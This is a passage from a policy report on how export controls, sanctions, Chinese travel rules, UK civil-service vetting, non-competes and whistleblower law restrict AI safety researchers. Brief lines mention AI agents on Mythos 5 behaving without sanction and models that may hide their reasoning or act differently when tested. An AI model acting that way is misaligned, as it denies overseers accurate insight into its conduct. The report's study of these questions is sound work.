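If vetting is not enough and the technology is controlled, the company has to apply for a licence. Each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials examine for signs that the person might pass the technology on. They can approve the application on condition that the company follows its control plan. While the application is pending, the employee must stay away from the controlled work. Federal rules generally give the agencies up to 90 days to decide, which would use up most of a four-month fellowship.

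### Chinese nationals and weapons tests

The burden is heaviest for Chinese citizens. Some EAR exceptions let companies share certain controlled technology with citizens of partner countries without a licence, but none does the same for Chinese citizens. Just Security cites the research group MacroPolo, which found that 38 percent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and similar conferences had done their undergraduate degrees in China. Many of the people a safety team might want to hire will therefore need individual licences if their work involves controlled technology.

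Weapons tests raise a further problem, because some of a model's answers could fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's stricter rules on military technology, instead of the EAR. The department's policy under the ITAR is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Former citizenship also matters under the ITAR. If a researcher gives up Chinese citizenship and becomes a Canadian, BIS generally treats any release to them as an export to Canada, but the State Department treats it as an export to China as well.

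A lab cannot always know which rules apply to a model's answer until the model has written it. Someone testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent is trying to obtain the kind of information the rules restrict. Just Security concludes that labs may have to exclude Chinese nationals from certain tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, though not from using models in general. Those tests are a central part of safety evaluation, and few people have the expertise to run them.

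A lab that rejected all Chinese applicants for such jobs out of caution would create another legal risk, because US law generally forbids employers to choose staff by national origin, with limited exceptions for national security. Judging each applicant by their contacts and conduct is easier to defend, and fairer to a researcher who left China years ago and has no ties to its government.

### Background checks in California

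State law makes such individual checks harder. Most leading US labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies if an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background. The employer must tell the candidate what the investigation covers, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. Lyons worried that a counterintelligence report might reveal to a suspected agent what investigators know. The duties also protect innocent people. If an investigator confused a Chinese researcher with someone of the same name, the researcher could correct the mistake only after seeing the report.

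The federal government may take over part of the vetting. About a week before the Anthropic order, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help AI companies protect their most advanced models, including by vetting their staff. The agencies could withhold sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. Just Security supports this and suggests that Congress override the California procedures for a small set of sensitive AI jobs. Researchers in those jobs would lose their right to see the report, and would need another way to challenge a recommendation that might end their careers in the field.

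### Safety work that stopped

The clearest known interruption was at the UK AI Security Institute, one of the main government bodies that test advanced models. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The Next Web reported that the institute was evaluating the two models when it lost access to them. The institute later published findings about unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents running on Mythos 5, so the ban did not end its work on that model.

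The effect inside Anthropic is harder to establish. Albergotti (2026) noted in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals. They lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days, though the order allowed Anthropic to let its American staff continue using the models. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic trained its new filter during those weeks, but it has not said whether the foreign employees' loss of access slowed the work. No specific internal safety project is publicly known to have stopped.

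Outside researchers lost access to Fable 5 regardless of their nationality. An American fellow in Berkeley who was halfway through an experiment on it would have had to wait or switch to another model, just as Marina would have in São Paulo. Switching is a nuisance in most projects, but it can ruin a study of how a particular model behaves.

Although the controls are gone, foreign testers have since had less access to some new models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute for testing, which was a first for an Anthropic model. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, similar American organisations did get access, and British officials feared a wider protectionist trend among US companies. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 only that month, after months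 of talks (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Later in September, Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* reported that the institute would not get to test further new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The June order may have caused this, but the link is unproven. Anthropic has not explained its decision on Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI gave the institute early access to GPT-6 Astra in late August, two months after the order ended. Still, a company that has just lost two models over foreign access has reason to be careful about which foreigners get early access to the next one.

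### The threat of another order

When Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane pointed out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that his letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary government review of unreleased models, lasting up to 30 days, and ruled out compulsory licences. In July, however, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that process. Kessler also expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models.

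On 3 August, in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators asked the administration to explain its policy within 30 days. They asked whether the government would again use export controls against foreigners inside the United States, and how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees who posed no security risk.

In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended export controls as an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited earlier limits on foreigners' use of technology. He also said that Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw its model. Michael is a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force and handles its relations with the companies.

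A future directive could mainly target foreign staff. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models before the Anthropic order, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after the industry objected. A lab worried about such a ban has a reason to assign its most urgent safety work, such as testing a model in the last weeks before release, to citizens and green-card holders, who could keep working if another directive arrived.

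## Sanctions and exit controls: the NeurIPS 2026 rule and Chinese researchers

Export controls restrict what a foreign researcher may use, while sanctions restrict whom Americans may deal with. In March 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, misread US sanctions law and excluded many more Chinese researchers than the law required. They corrected the mistake within four days, but by then Chinese scientific bodies had called for a boycott. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese government was deciding which AI staff at private companies could travel abroad.

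### The rule and the boycott

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the most prestigious venues for machine-learning research, including work on safety. According to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, Tsinghua University in Beijing appeared on 390 NeurIPS papers in 2025, more than any other institution. Roughly half of that year's papers came from researchers with a Chinese academic background.

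A California charity runs NeurIPS, so US sanctions law applies even when the conference meets in Sydney, as it does this month. In a handbook for authors published on 23 March, the charity said the law prohibited providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to anyone representing a sanctioned institution, so NeurIPS could not accept their papers. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis that reproduces the original wording, explains that the handbook linked to a general search tool from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. *中国学术界的这次集体发声意义深远* (王, 2026), an opinion article, put the number of excluded Chinese organisations at more than 800.

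On 25 March, the China Computer Federation urged Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It also threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues, according to Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). Two days later, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding attendance and stop counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" in applications for its own projects. Researchers elsewhere objected too, and WIRED found at least six who had publicly declined to be area chairs, the senior volunteers who oversee reviewing.

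NeurIPS at first defended the rule as a legal requirement. On 27 March, NeurIPS (2026) apologised and said that, because of a miscommunication with its lawyers, it had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than it had to follow. Baptista reported for Reuters that the conference's earlier rules had barred only organisations on the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list.

### Three lists with different effects

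The SDN list names people and organisations, such as drug traffickers and terrorist groups, whose assets the United States has frozen. Americans generally may not do business with them or provide them with services.

The Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies is much weaker, and does not stop Americans from reviewing those companies' papers. The order that OFAC (2021) published bars Americans from buying or selling the companies' publicly traded securities. Huawei is on the list, and Seward & Kissel (2021) reported that OFAC had added SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, three companies known for facial recognition.

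The Commerce Department's own Entity List restricts exports of goods, software and technology to the organisations on it. Huawei is on this list too, along with Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The list does not stop their researchers from publishing, because the export rules do not cover published research.

Accounts differ on whether the NeurIPS rule covered the Entity List. WIRED reported that the linked database included it. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) said the link led to OFAC's search tool, which would normally cover only Treasury lists. The answer would have determined whether NeurIPS accepted papers from some major universities. A researcher at Beihang could not have settled this from the handbook, because it referred to "trade restrictions" as well as sanctions.

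### Whether peer review is a service

NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page now bars only SDNs and anyone the conference "reasonably believes" represents or is affiliated with one. This may still go further than the law, because NeurIPS does not define "affiliated", while OFAC normally extends a block to companies at least half owned by blocked persons. The new text also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department, which suggests NeurIPS corrected the rule in a hurry.

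No court has decided whether peer review is a service, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. The closest guidance is a letter that OFAC wrote in November 2024 to settle a lawsuit. An American nonprofit, the Foundation for Global Political Exchange, had wanted several sanctioned people to speak at a political discussion in Beirut. As Hogan Lovells' *OFAC takes the position that certain kinds of SDN participation* explains, OFAC agreed that this was not a prohibited service because the nonprofit:

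- had no financial dealings with the speakers
- gave them no travel, lodging or fees
- organised the event alone
- did not train or help them beforehand.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute and Foundation for Global Political Exchange Settle Case* described the letter as protecting other groups that hold political discussions. Hogan Lovells read it more narrowly. The narrow reading is safer for a scientific conference like NeurIPS, because NeurIPS charges for registration and its reviewers tell authors how to improve their papers, which looks more like helping them than listening to a speech does.

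The law behind most sanctions also exempts "information or informational materials", so an American can import and distribute a finished paper from a sanctioned country. It is less clear whether the exemption covers reviewing and editing before publication. OFAC does not apply the exemption to people it has blocked under its main terrorism programme.

For some countries, OFAC allows otherwise prohibited work through a standing permission called a general licence. The one for Iran, set out in eCFR's *Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing*, lets Americans edit Iranian manuscripts and collaborate on writing them. It excludes the Iranian government but not Iranian universities or their staff. It does not authorise Americans to provide or receive services for developing software. An American could use it to write a theory paper with a mathematician in Tehran,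 but might need separate permission if the two built tools together for an interpretability project.

The government can also withdraw such permissions. UC San Diego's *Overview of Selected U.S. Sanctions on Iran* lists a different licence, for academic exchanges, as suspended indefinitely from 24 August 2026.

### Why organisers exclude too many people

A US organisation that provides a prohibited service can face a civil penalty of more than $370,000 per violation, even for an honest mistake. It usually faces no penalty for rejecting a paper it could lawfully have accepted. A cautious lawyer therefore has good reason to recommend the broadest reading of the sanctions, and most of the harm falls on rejected authors.

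The same thing happened in 2019, after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes many computer science journals, stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. It then asked the government what the rule required. The government replied that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees*. *A message from the IEEE President* (Moura, 2019) announced that Huawei's employees could review again.

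NeurIPS does not appear to have received an equivalent answer from OFAC. The conference narrowed the rule based on its own reading of the law, so new lawyers or stricter enforcement could lead it to widen the rule again.

Chinese researchers also had unusual leverage to object, because NeurIPS depends on them for papers and reviewers. Researchers from Iran or Russia have less. The article that counted 800 Chinese organisations also mentions an allegation that in 2025 NeurIPS refused papers it had already accepted from Russian scholars, because of the scholars' institutional ties.

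The boycott continued after the rule ended. In April, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that CAST had not restored recognition of NeurIPS papers despite the apology. A former area chair said that many Chinese colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that submitting would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. An American charity's mistake had thus led a Chinese association to impose a penalty that fell on researchers in China.

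### Permission to leave China

In May, Bloomberg reported that China now required some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. China already had such limits for nuclear scientists, senior university researchers and executives of state companies. Some AI engineers had previously needed only to report their travel plans, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. Bloomberg's sources said that officials chose people based on their importance to China's AI ambitions, not just their employer or rank. The government has not published any criteria.

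Lin, a hypothetical engineer who studies jailbreaks at an AI company in Hangzhou, therefore could not look up whether she needed approval. A junior safety researcher may not be important enough to be on the list, but someone who understands how a leading company trains and protects its models could plausibly be on it, and is also the kind of person a Western safety group would most want to meet.

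Bloomberg later reported that the approval requirement also applied to the spouses and children of some executives and founders, even for short holidays. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, summarised Bloomberg's report and stressed that it described a review of each trip rather than a total ban. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

A separate regulation on leaving and entering China has been in force since 15 September. According to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), officials can stop people from leaving if they are suspected of endangering China's industry or technology by breaking rules on exports or technology trade. *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that China's immigration authority said ordinary travel was unaffected. Even if that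 is true for nearly everyone, a small group of AI specialists could still need permission to leave the country.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Under the draft, companies could not export large models trained on "core data", which China considers vital to national security, and would face restrictions on exporting models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that companies must register before exporting a listed technology and that public comments closed on 15 November.

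The draft covers transferring a model abroad or running it on foreign servers. An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said the draft would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or API (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). A safety tester in Berkeley could therefore keep sending prompts to a restricted model, but the Chinese company would have to go through the export process before giving the tester a copy of its unreleased weights.

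Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. This protects most finished safety research, but co-authors normally exchange code and results for months before they publish. If Lin sent a colleague in Berkeley her company's unpublished method for training an agent, that might count as an export, even if they planned to publish it later. The US exclusion for fundamental research has a similar gap.

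### What could stop a Chinese safety researcher

| Rule | Visiting abroad | Co-writing | Presenting at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| US SDN list, if it names her employer | A US host generally could not support the visit | Legally risky for an American co-author | NeurIPS would refuse the paper |
| US military-industrial list | No effect | No effect | No effect since the correction |
| US Entity List | No direct effect | A licence may be necessary to share controlled technology | No effect since the correction |
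| CAST's boycott | No effect | No effect | Allowed, but with no CAST funding or credit in its project applications |
| Chinese travel approval or exit ban | Could stop her | No direct effect | Could stop her from attending |
| Draft Chinese export controls | No direct effect | Could delay or prevent sharing of unpublished technology | Published work is exempt |

For most Chinese safety researchers, the US lists are now a smaller obstacle than travel. If Lin needed approval to leave, she could not use a visa without it, and her US visa application could still fail, as Zifan Wang's did. A US lab that hired her might need a licence to show her its technology. She could avoid these steps by writing the paper online with her American colleague, using public models and data, and letting the colleague present it.

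### Joint safety work

Chinese and Western researchers have kept working together on safety. In April 2025, researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met in Singapore. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. That same month, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and co-authors including scholars at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which proposes four safeguards for companies whose AI agents do much of their AI research.

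In July 2025, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Shanghai and called for international red lines on AI. Chinese participants need neither exit approval nor a foreign visa when a meeting is held in China. China also nominated a member of the advisory panel for the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026.

These projects show that Chinese and Western researchers can still agree on risks and priorities. The projects required little or no exchange of unreleased technology, so they are weak evidence that a joint experiment on a company's newest model would be possible.

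Evidence on ordinary co-authorship is mixed. WIRED found that American and Chinese researchers had largely continued to write NeurIPS papers together. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and told The Wire China that US–Chinese collaboration in AI had peaked in 2019. Both could be right, since Zhang looked well beyond a single conference. The 2026 rules cannot have caused the decline she described, which began earlier. Neither analysis separates safety research from the rest of AI.

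Many of the reports of harm are still fears or personal observations. Mengye Ren of New York University told The Wire China that colleagues worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Neither account shows how much of the change came from sanctions rather than visas or earlier US investigations of Chinese scientists. No one appears to have publicly attributed the cancellation of a joint safety project to the NeurIPS rule or to China's travel controls.

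The papers at this month's conference are a partial test of the boycott's effect, because authors had to submit them in May, after both the apology and CAST's decision to withhold recognition. If the share from Chinese universities fell sharply from 2025 while the number of their papers at similar conferences held steady, the boycott would be the most likely explanation.

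## Hiring at the UK AI Security Institute: nationality, clearance and non-compete clauses

Governments also exclude safety researchers through their own hiring rules. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has about 200 staff, according to its recent advertisement for a director. They work in the civil service, which restricts the hiring of foreigners, and some posts need a security clearance that normally requires years of British residence. Candidates from AI companies may also have signed contracts that limit where they can work next or what they can say.

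### Nationality, visas and pay

The civil service nationality rules, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Annex A*, generally bar the civil service from employing "aliens". An alien is anyone who is not a British, Irish or Commonwealth citizen or a "British protected person", a rare status left over from the empire. Some Europeans and Turks who had rights in Britain before Brexit took full effect are exempt. A department can hire any other alien under a five-year certificate if no suitably qualified UK national is available or the candidate has exceptional qualifications or experience.

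Only UK nationals can hold "reserved" posts, which include every job in the intelligence agencies. A minister can reserve other jobs that involve access to intelligence. According to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment* guidance, about 75 percent of posts are open to Commonwealth and European nationals.

The AI Security Institute is more open to foreign nationals than most of the civil service. Its *Careers* page says it can hire "almost all nationalities" for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while candidates for other roles must meet the standard nationality rules. The page does not name the excluded nationalities or explain how the institute can do this despite the ban on aliens. The institute probably uses certificates, since experienced AI safety researchers are scarce enough to meet the test.

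The AI Security Institute does not seem to offer visa sponsorship for every technical job. Two of its civil service advertisements reposted on a jobs site, *Research Scientist, AISI* and *Workstream Lead*, used the standard nationality list and ruled out sponsorship. The department said it had a sponsorship licence but could use it only for certain roles. Neither repost is dated, so they may reflect an older policy.

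The institute was more flexible in two notices from 2026, both now closed, which told applicants that it "may be able to offer roles" to people of any nationality. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* was for a post on the Model Transparency team, which studies whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently when tested. *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* was for someone to test whether specialised biology models could help people cause harm.

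| Post | Who could apply | Security checks | Visa sponsorship | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Transparency, June 2026 | Possibly any nationality | Baseline check; preference for people eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check | Available for technical roles, according to the careers page | Usually £85,000–£95,000 |
| General research scientist, undated | Standard nationality list | Baseline check | No | £85,000–£135,000 |
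| Workstream lead, undated | Standard nationality list | Security Check | No | £125,000–£135,000 |
| Chem-Bio, September 2026 | Possibly any nationality, but based in the UK | Security Check and Developed Vetting | Not mentioned in the notice | £65,000–£145,000 |

These salaries are high for the civil service but lower than what AI companies offer. A special allowance for technical staff makes up a large part of them. An Anthropic fellow in London earns at a rate of about £120,000 a year, more than a typical researcher on the Model Transparency team. But the researcher would get paid leave and an employer's pension contribution of about £12,800 a year, which the fellow might not get.

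The institute also had to change how it recruits, because civil servants are normally hired through open competition and the candidates it wanted expected to go from application to first day in about a week. According to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, agreed in advance that the institute could fill certain kinds of role without a full competition, as long as it held technical and behavioural interviews and reported whom it hired. The exemption does not cover nationality or vetting requirements. The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 of the institute's better-paid appointments over about six months, all for 24 months.

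### Clearance and years of residence

Everyone in the civil service goes through a baseline check of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. Above it are three levels of clearance that matter at the institute, which the government's *National security vetting* guidance describes:

- The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) adds a security questionnaire and a search of the records of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency.
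- The Security Check (SC) adds credit and financial history, and allows regular access to SECRET material.
- Developed Vetting (DV) adds a full review of personal finances, a long interview and interviews with referees, and allows regular access to TOP SECRET material.

None of these levels has a single fixed residence requirement. The institute's careers page gives two or more years of recent UK residence for CTC and SC, and ten or more for DV, but its Chem-Bio notice gives five years for SC. For CTC, the minister Abena Oppong-Asare told Parliament in *Civil Servants* (2025) that the recommended period was three years. Applicants should go by the notice for the job they want and ask about any shortfall. A lack of UK residence does not necessarily prevent clearance, according to *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020) from Senedd Research, the Welsh parliament's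 research service. The checks need only produce enough information for a decision, though this is harder when most of someone's records are abroad.

### Three candidates

Owen, a hypothetical British graduate in machine learning, has always lived in the UK. He meets the nationality rules for every post and the residence period for every clearance. His main obstacle is his lack of experience. But if he had spent the past three years at a university in Zurich, he would not meet the recommended residence period even for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), despite being British.

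Kavya, an engineer from Bengaluru, moved to London in March 2026 on a visa tied to a software company. India is in the Commonwealth, so the ban on aliens does not apply to her. The institute would have to sponsor a new visa for her, which it could do for the Model Transparency post but not for the two posts on the standard list. She would have to provide documents covering her time in India for the baseline check. She would not reach three years of residence until March 2029, so she could not yet satisfy the institute's "strong preference" for CTC eligibility. For the Chem-Bio post, she would normally have to wait until 2031 for SC clearance and 2036 for DV clearance.

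Jun is a Chinese national who has lived in London for ten years, first as a student and then as a biologist. According to UK Visas and Immigration's *Long residence* guidance, people can get indefinite leave to remain, the British equivalent of a green card, after ten years' continuous lawful residence. If Jun has it, he no longer needs a sponsor. He also meets the normal residence period for every clearance, including Developed Vetting (DV).

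But Jun is still an alien under the nationality rules. The institute's careers page lists indefinite leave to remain as one way to qualify for a non-technical role, but the official rules accept it only from people who were eligible for the EU settlement scheme. So he would probably need a certificate to work on AI policy there, though he could apply for the Model Transparency job.

Jun's chances at the Chem-Bio post are harder to judge. The institute asks on the application form whether candidates are citizens of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the five countries in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance. It does not explain how it uses the answer. UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained* says officers may need to understand applicants' nationality and overseas connections, especially with countries that have "more challenging relationships" with the UK. Jun could meet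 every published condition and still fail because of relatives in China.

He could apply for British citizenship, normally a year after getting indefinite leave to remain. China does not recognise dual nationality, so he would lose his Chinese passport and might need a visa to see his parents. Even then, vetting officers could consider his origins. When the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was hiring for one post that required DV, it asked applicants for their nationality at birth as well as their current one.

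### Whether clearance is worth its cost

The case for requiring clearance is strong for some of this work. The Chem-Bio team works with the security services, and an attacker could learn from its results which models are most useful and which safeguards fail. AI companies also give the institute access to models before release, and they would have less reason to if they doubted its staff. Residence periods are a crude measure of trustworthiness, but vetting officers need reliable records to check a person properly.

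Clearance delays affect the institute as well as applicants. SC usually takes six weeks and DV six to nine months, according to *How long does it take to obtain security clearance in the UK?* from the jobs site Security Cleared Jobs. UK Security Vetting advises people not to leave their current job until they have clearance and a start date. A candidate who also has an offer from an AI company may take it rather than wait. If DV took nine months, a researcher appointed for 24 months would lack full access for more than a third of the appointment.

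The *United Kingdom Security Vetting* guidance says that employers do not legally have to tell new recruits why they were refused on security grounds, and that applicants without a job offer cannot appeal. As with vetting inside US companies, this secrecy protects sources but makes mistakes hard to correct.

The institute excludes fewer candidates by not requiring Security Check (SC) or Developed Vetting (DV) clearance for every research job. Much of the Model Transparency team's work uses models that anyone can download, so there is little reason to require ten years' residence for it. The case for vetting is stronger in dangerous-capability testing, but few people understand both virology and machine learning, even before vetting rules some of them out.

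### The American and European institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can hire from a much narrower range of nationalities because it is part of a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A 1976 executive order generally limits the permanent federal civil service to US citizens and nationals, and Congress also restricts the use of federal money to pay other people. Agencies can make exceptions if they cannot find a qualified citizen, but a green card is not normally enough. Marina could therefore spend ten years at a nonprofit in Berkeley and still be ineligible for most jobs at CAISI, while Jun, with the same immigration status in Britain, could at least apply for a technical role at the UK institute.

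The EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models, is part of the European Commission. Its staff must normally be citizens of an EU country and know at least two EU languages, though the Commission can make exceptions on nationality. British citizens have not met the nationality requirement since Brexit. EU citizens can apply while living outside the EU. If Marina had a Portuguese passport through a grandparent, as many Brazilians do, she could apply from São Paulo and would not need a visa. The Office also buys technical work from outside organisations, so a researcher without EU citizenship may be able to contribute through a contractor.

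### Non-compete clauses at Google DeepMind

A candidate who meets all the government's conditions may still have obligations to a former employer. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had used non-compete clauses to stop some staff in Britain from joining rivals. The clauses lasted six months for some engineers and up to a year for senior researchers, and the company kept paying staff during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director then at Microsoft, wrote that desperate DeepMind staff contacted him every week to ask how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. He was recruiting for a competitor, so he had his own reasons to object. Google said it used the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

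A researcher who spends 2026 on a paid year off is still earning, but will return to a field that has changed a lot while they were away from advanced models. Non-compete clauses probably restrict moves to government or charities less than moves to other companies. The UK institute does not compete with Google, and its staff include former DeepMind employees. A broadly worded clause is more likely to cover a London startup that sells safety tests to AI companies, or Anthropic's safety team. DeepMind's contracts are not public, so it is unclear which employers they cover.

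English courts presume that a non-compete is an unlawful restraint of trade. The employer can enforce it only by showing that it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than is reasonable. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the UK Supreme Court found that a recruitment firm's six-month clause was too broad, but removed the words that made it so and upheld the rest. An employee therefore cannot assume that a badly drafted clause is unenforceable, and few researchers want to pay to challenge one in court.

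By contrast, California law has since 1872 voided any contract that stops someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow or reasonable restraints. The policy favours workers' freedom to move and the spread of skills between companies, but employers can still sue over stolen trade secrets. A Google researcher in California can join Anthropic the day after leaving, while a colleague doing the same work in London may have to wait a year.

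Since 2024, California has also treated non-competes as void wherever the employee signed them. That could help a DeepMind researcher who moves to San Francisco, but an English court would probably still apply English law to a London contract.

The UK government proposed a three-month limit in 2023, when it estimated that about five million employees had non-compete clauses. It never passed the necessary law. In November 2025, the current government published a working paper with several options:

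- a legal limit on how long the clauses can last
- a complete ban
- a ban for people who earn less than a set amount
- a ban below that amount combined with a time limit above it.

The consultation closed in February 2026, and no limit on non-compete clauses appears to have become law. A ban that applied only below a salary threshold would do little for AI researchers, who would almost certainly earn more than the threshold. Even a complete ban might change less than expected, because employers could write longer notice periods into contracts and pay people to stay at home during them. The 2023 proposal explicitly did not restrict that practice.

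### OpenAI's exit agreements

California bans non-compete clauses but allows some contracts that restrict what former employees can say. Until May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported on the practice in Vox, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign or broke the agreement, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary.

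Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI over safety concerns, refused to sign, believing this would cost him equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Someone who signed would have been of limited use to a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies, because publishing a critical report on OpenAI could have put their savings at risk.

The day after Vox's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. The documents also showed that the company could exclude former employees from sales of its shares. Since OpenAI was private, those sales were almost the only way to turn equity into cash.

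Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual, and removed the terms from its standard exit papers. Nobody has shown that OpenAI ever carried out the threat, but people who feared losing their equity still had reason to keep quiet.

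OpenAI had a better case for ordinary confidentiality than for banning criticism. A company needs to protect model weights, security measures and methods for getting around safeguards. If employees could publish whatever they learned, managers might stop telling the safety team about problems. But a promise never to criticise a company also covers opinions and facts already public, and does nothing to protect trade secrets.

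### What whistleblowers may disclose

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other channels had failed, but accepted that companies could guard their trade secrets.

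The following month, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements had required staff to get permission before giving information to federal authorities and to waive any reward for doing so. Federal rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make them.

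California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides some of the protections sought in the open letter. It protects employees who reasonably believe that a developer of advanced models poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, even if the company is breaking no law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report such dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and contracts cannot prevent them from doing so. The largest developers must also have an anonymous reporting channel.

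The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address serious safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers such a danger by chance may have to rely on weaker general laws. It does not cover contractors, or fellows unless they legally count as employees. It also does not protect someone who goes straight to a journalist. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that senators introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors and forbid companies from making staff sign away their rights, but it does not appear to have passed.

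Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees, but only if they report a breach of the law, not just a danger.

British law has protected whistleblowers since the late 1990s and overrides any contract that would silence them. A DeepMind researcher in London can report a likely danger to health or safety even if the company has broken no law, but the conditions for going to the press are strict. Researchers at the AI Security Institute have less freedom because the law does not protect disclosures that are themselves crimes. The Official Secrets Act makes it a crime for civil servants to disclose certain damaging information about security or intelligence without permission, and it has no public-interest defence. A researcher who moved from DeepMind to a cleared post at the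 institute might therefore learn more about the most serious risks but have less legal protection for telling the public about them.

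## Independent researchers: grants and fiscal sponsors

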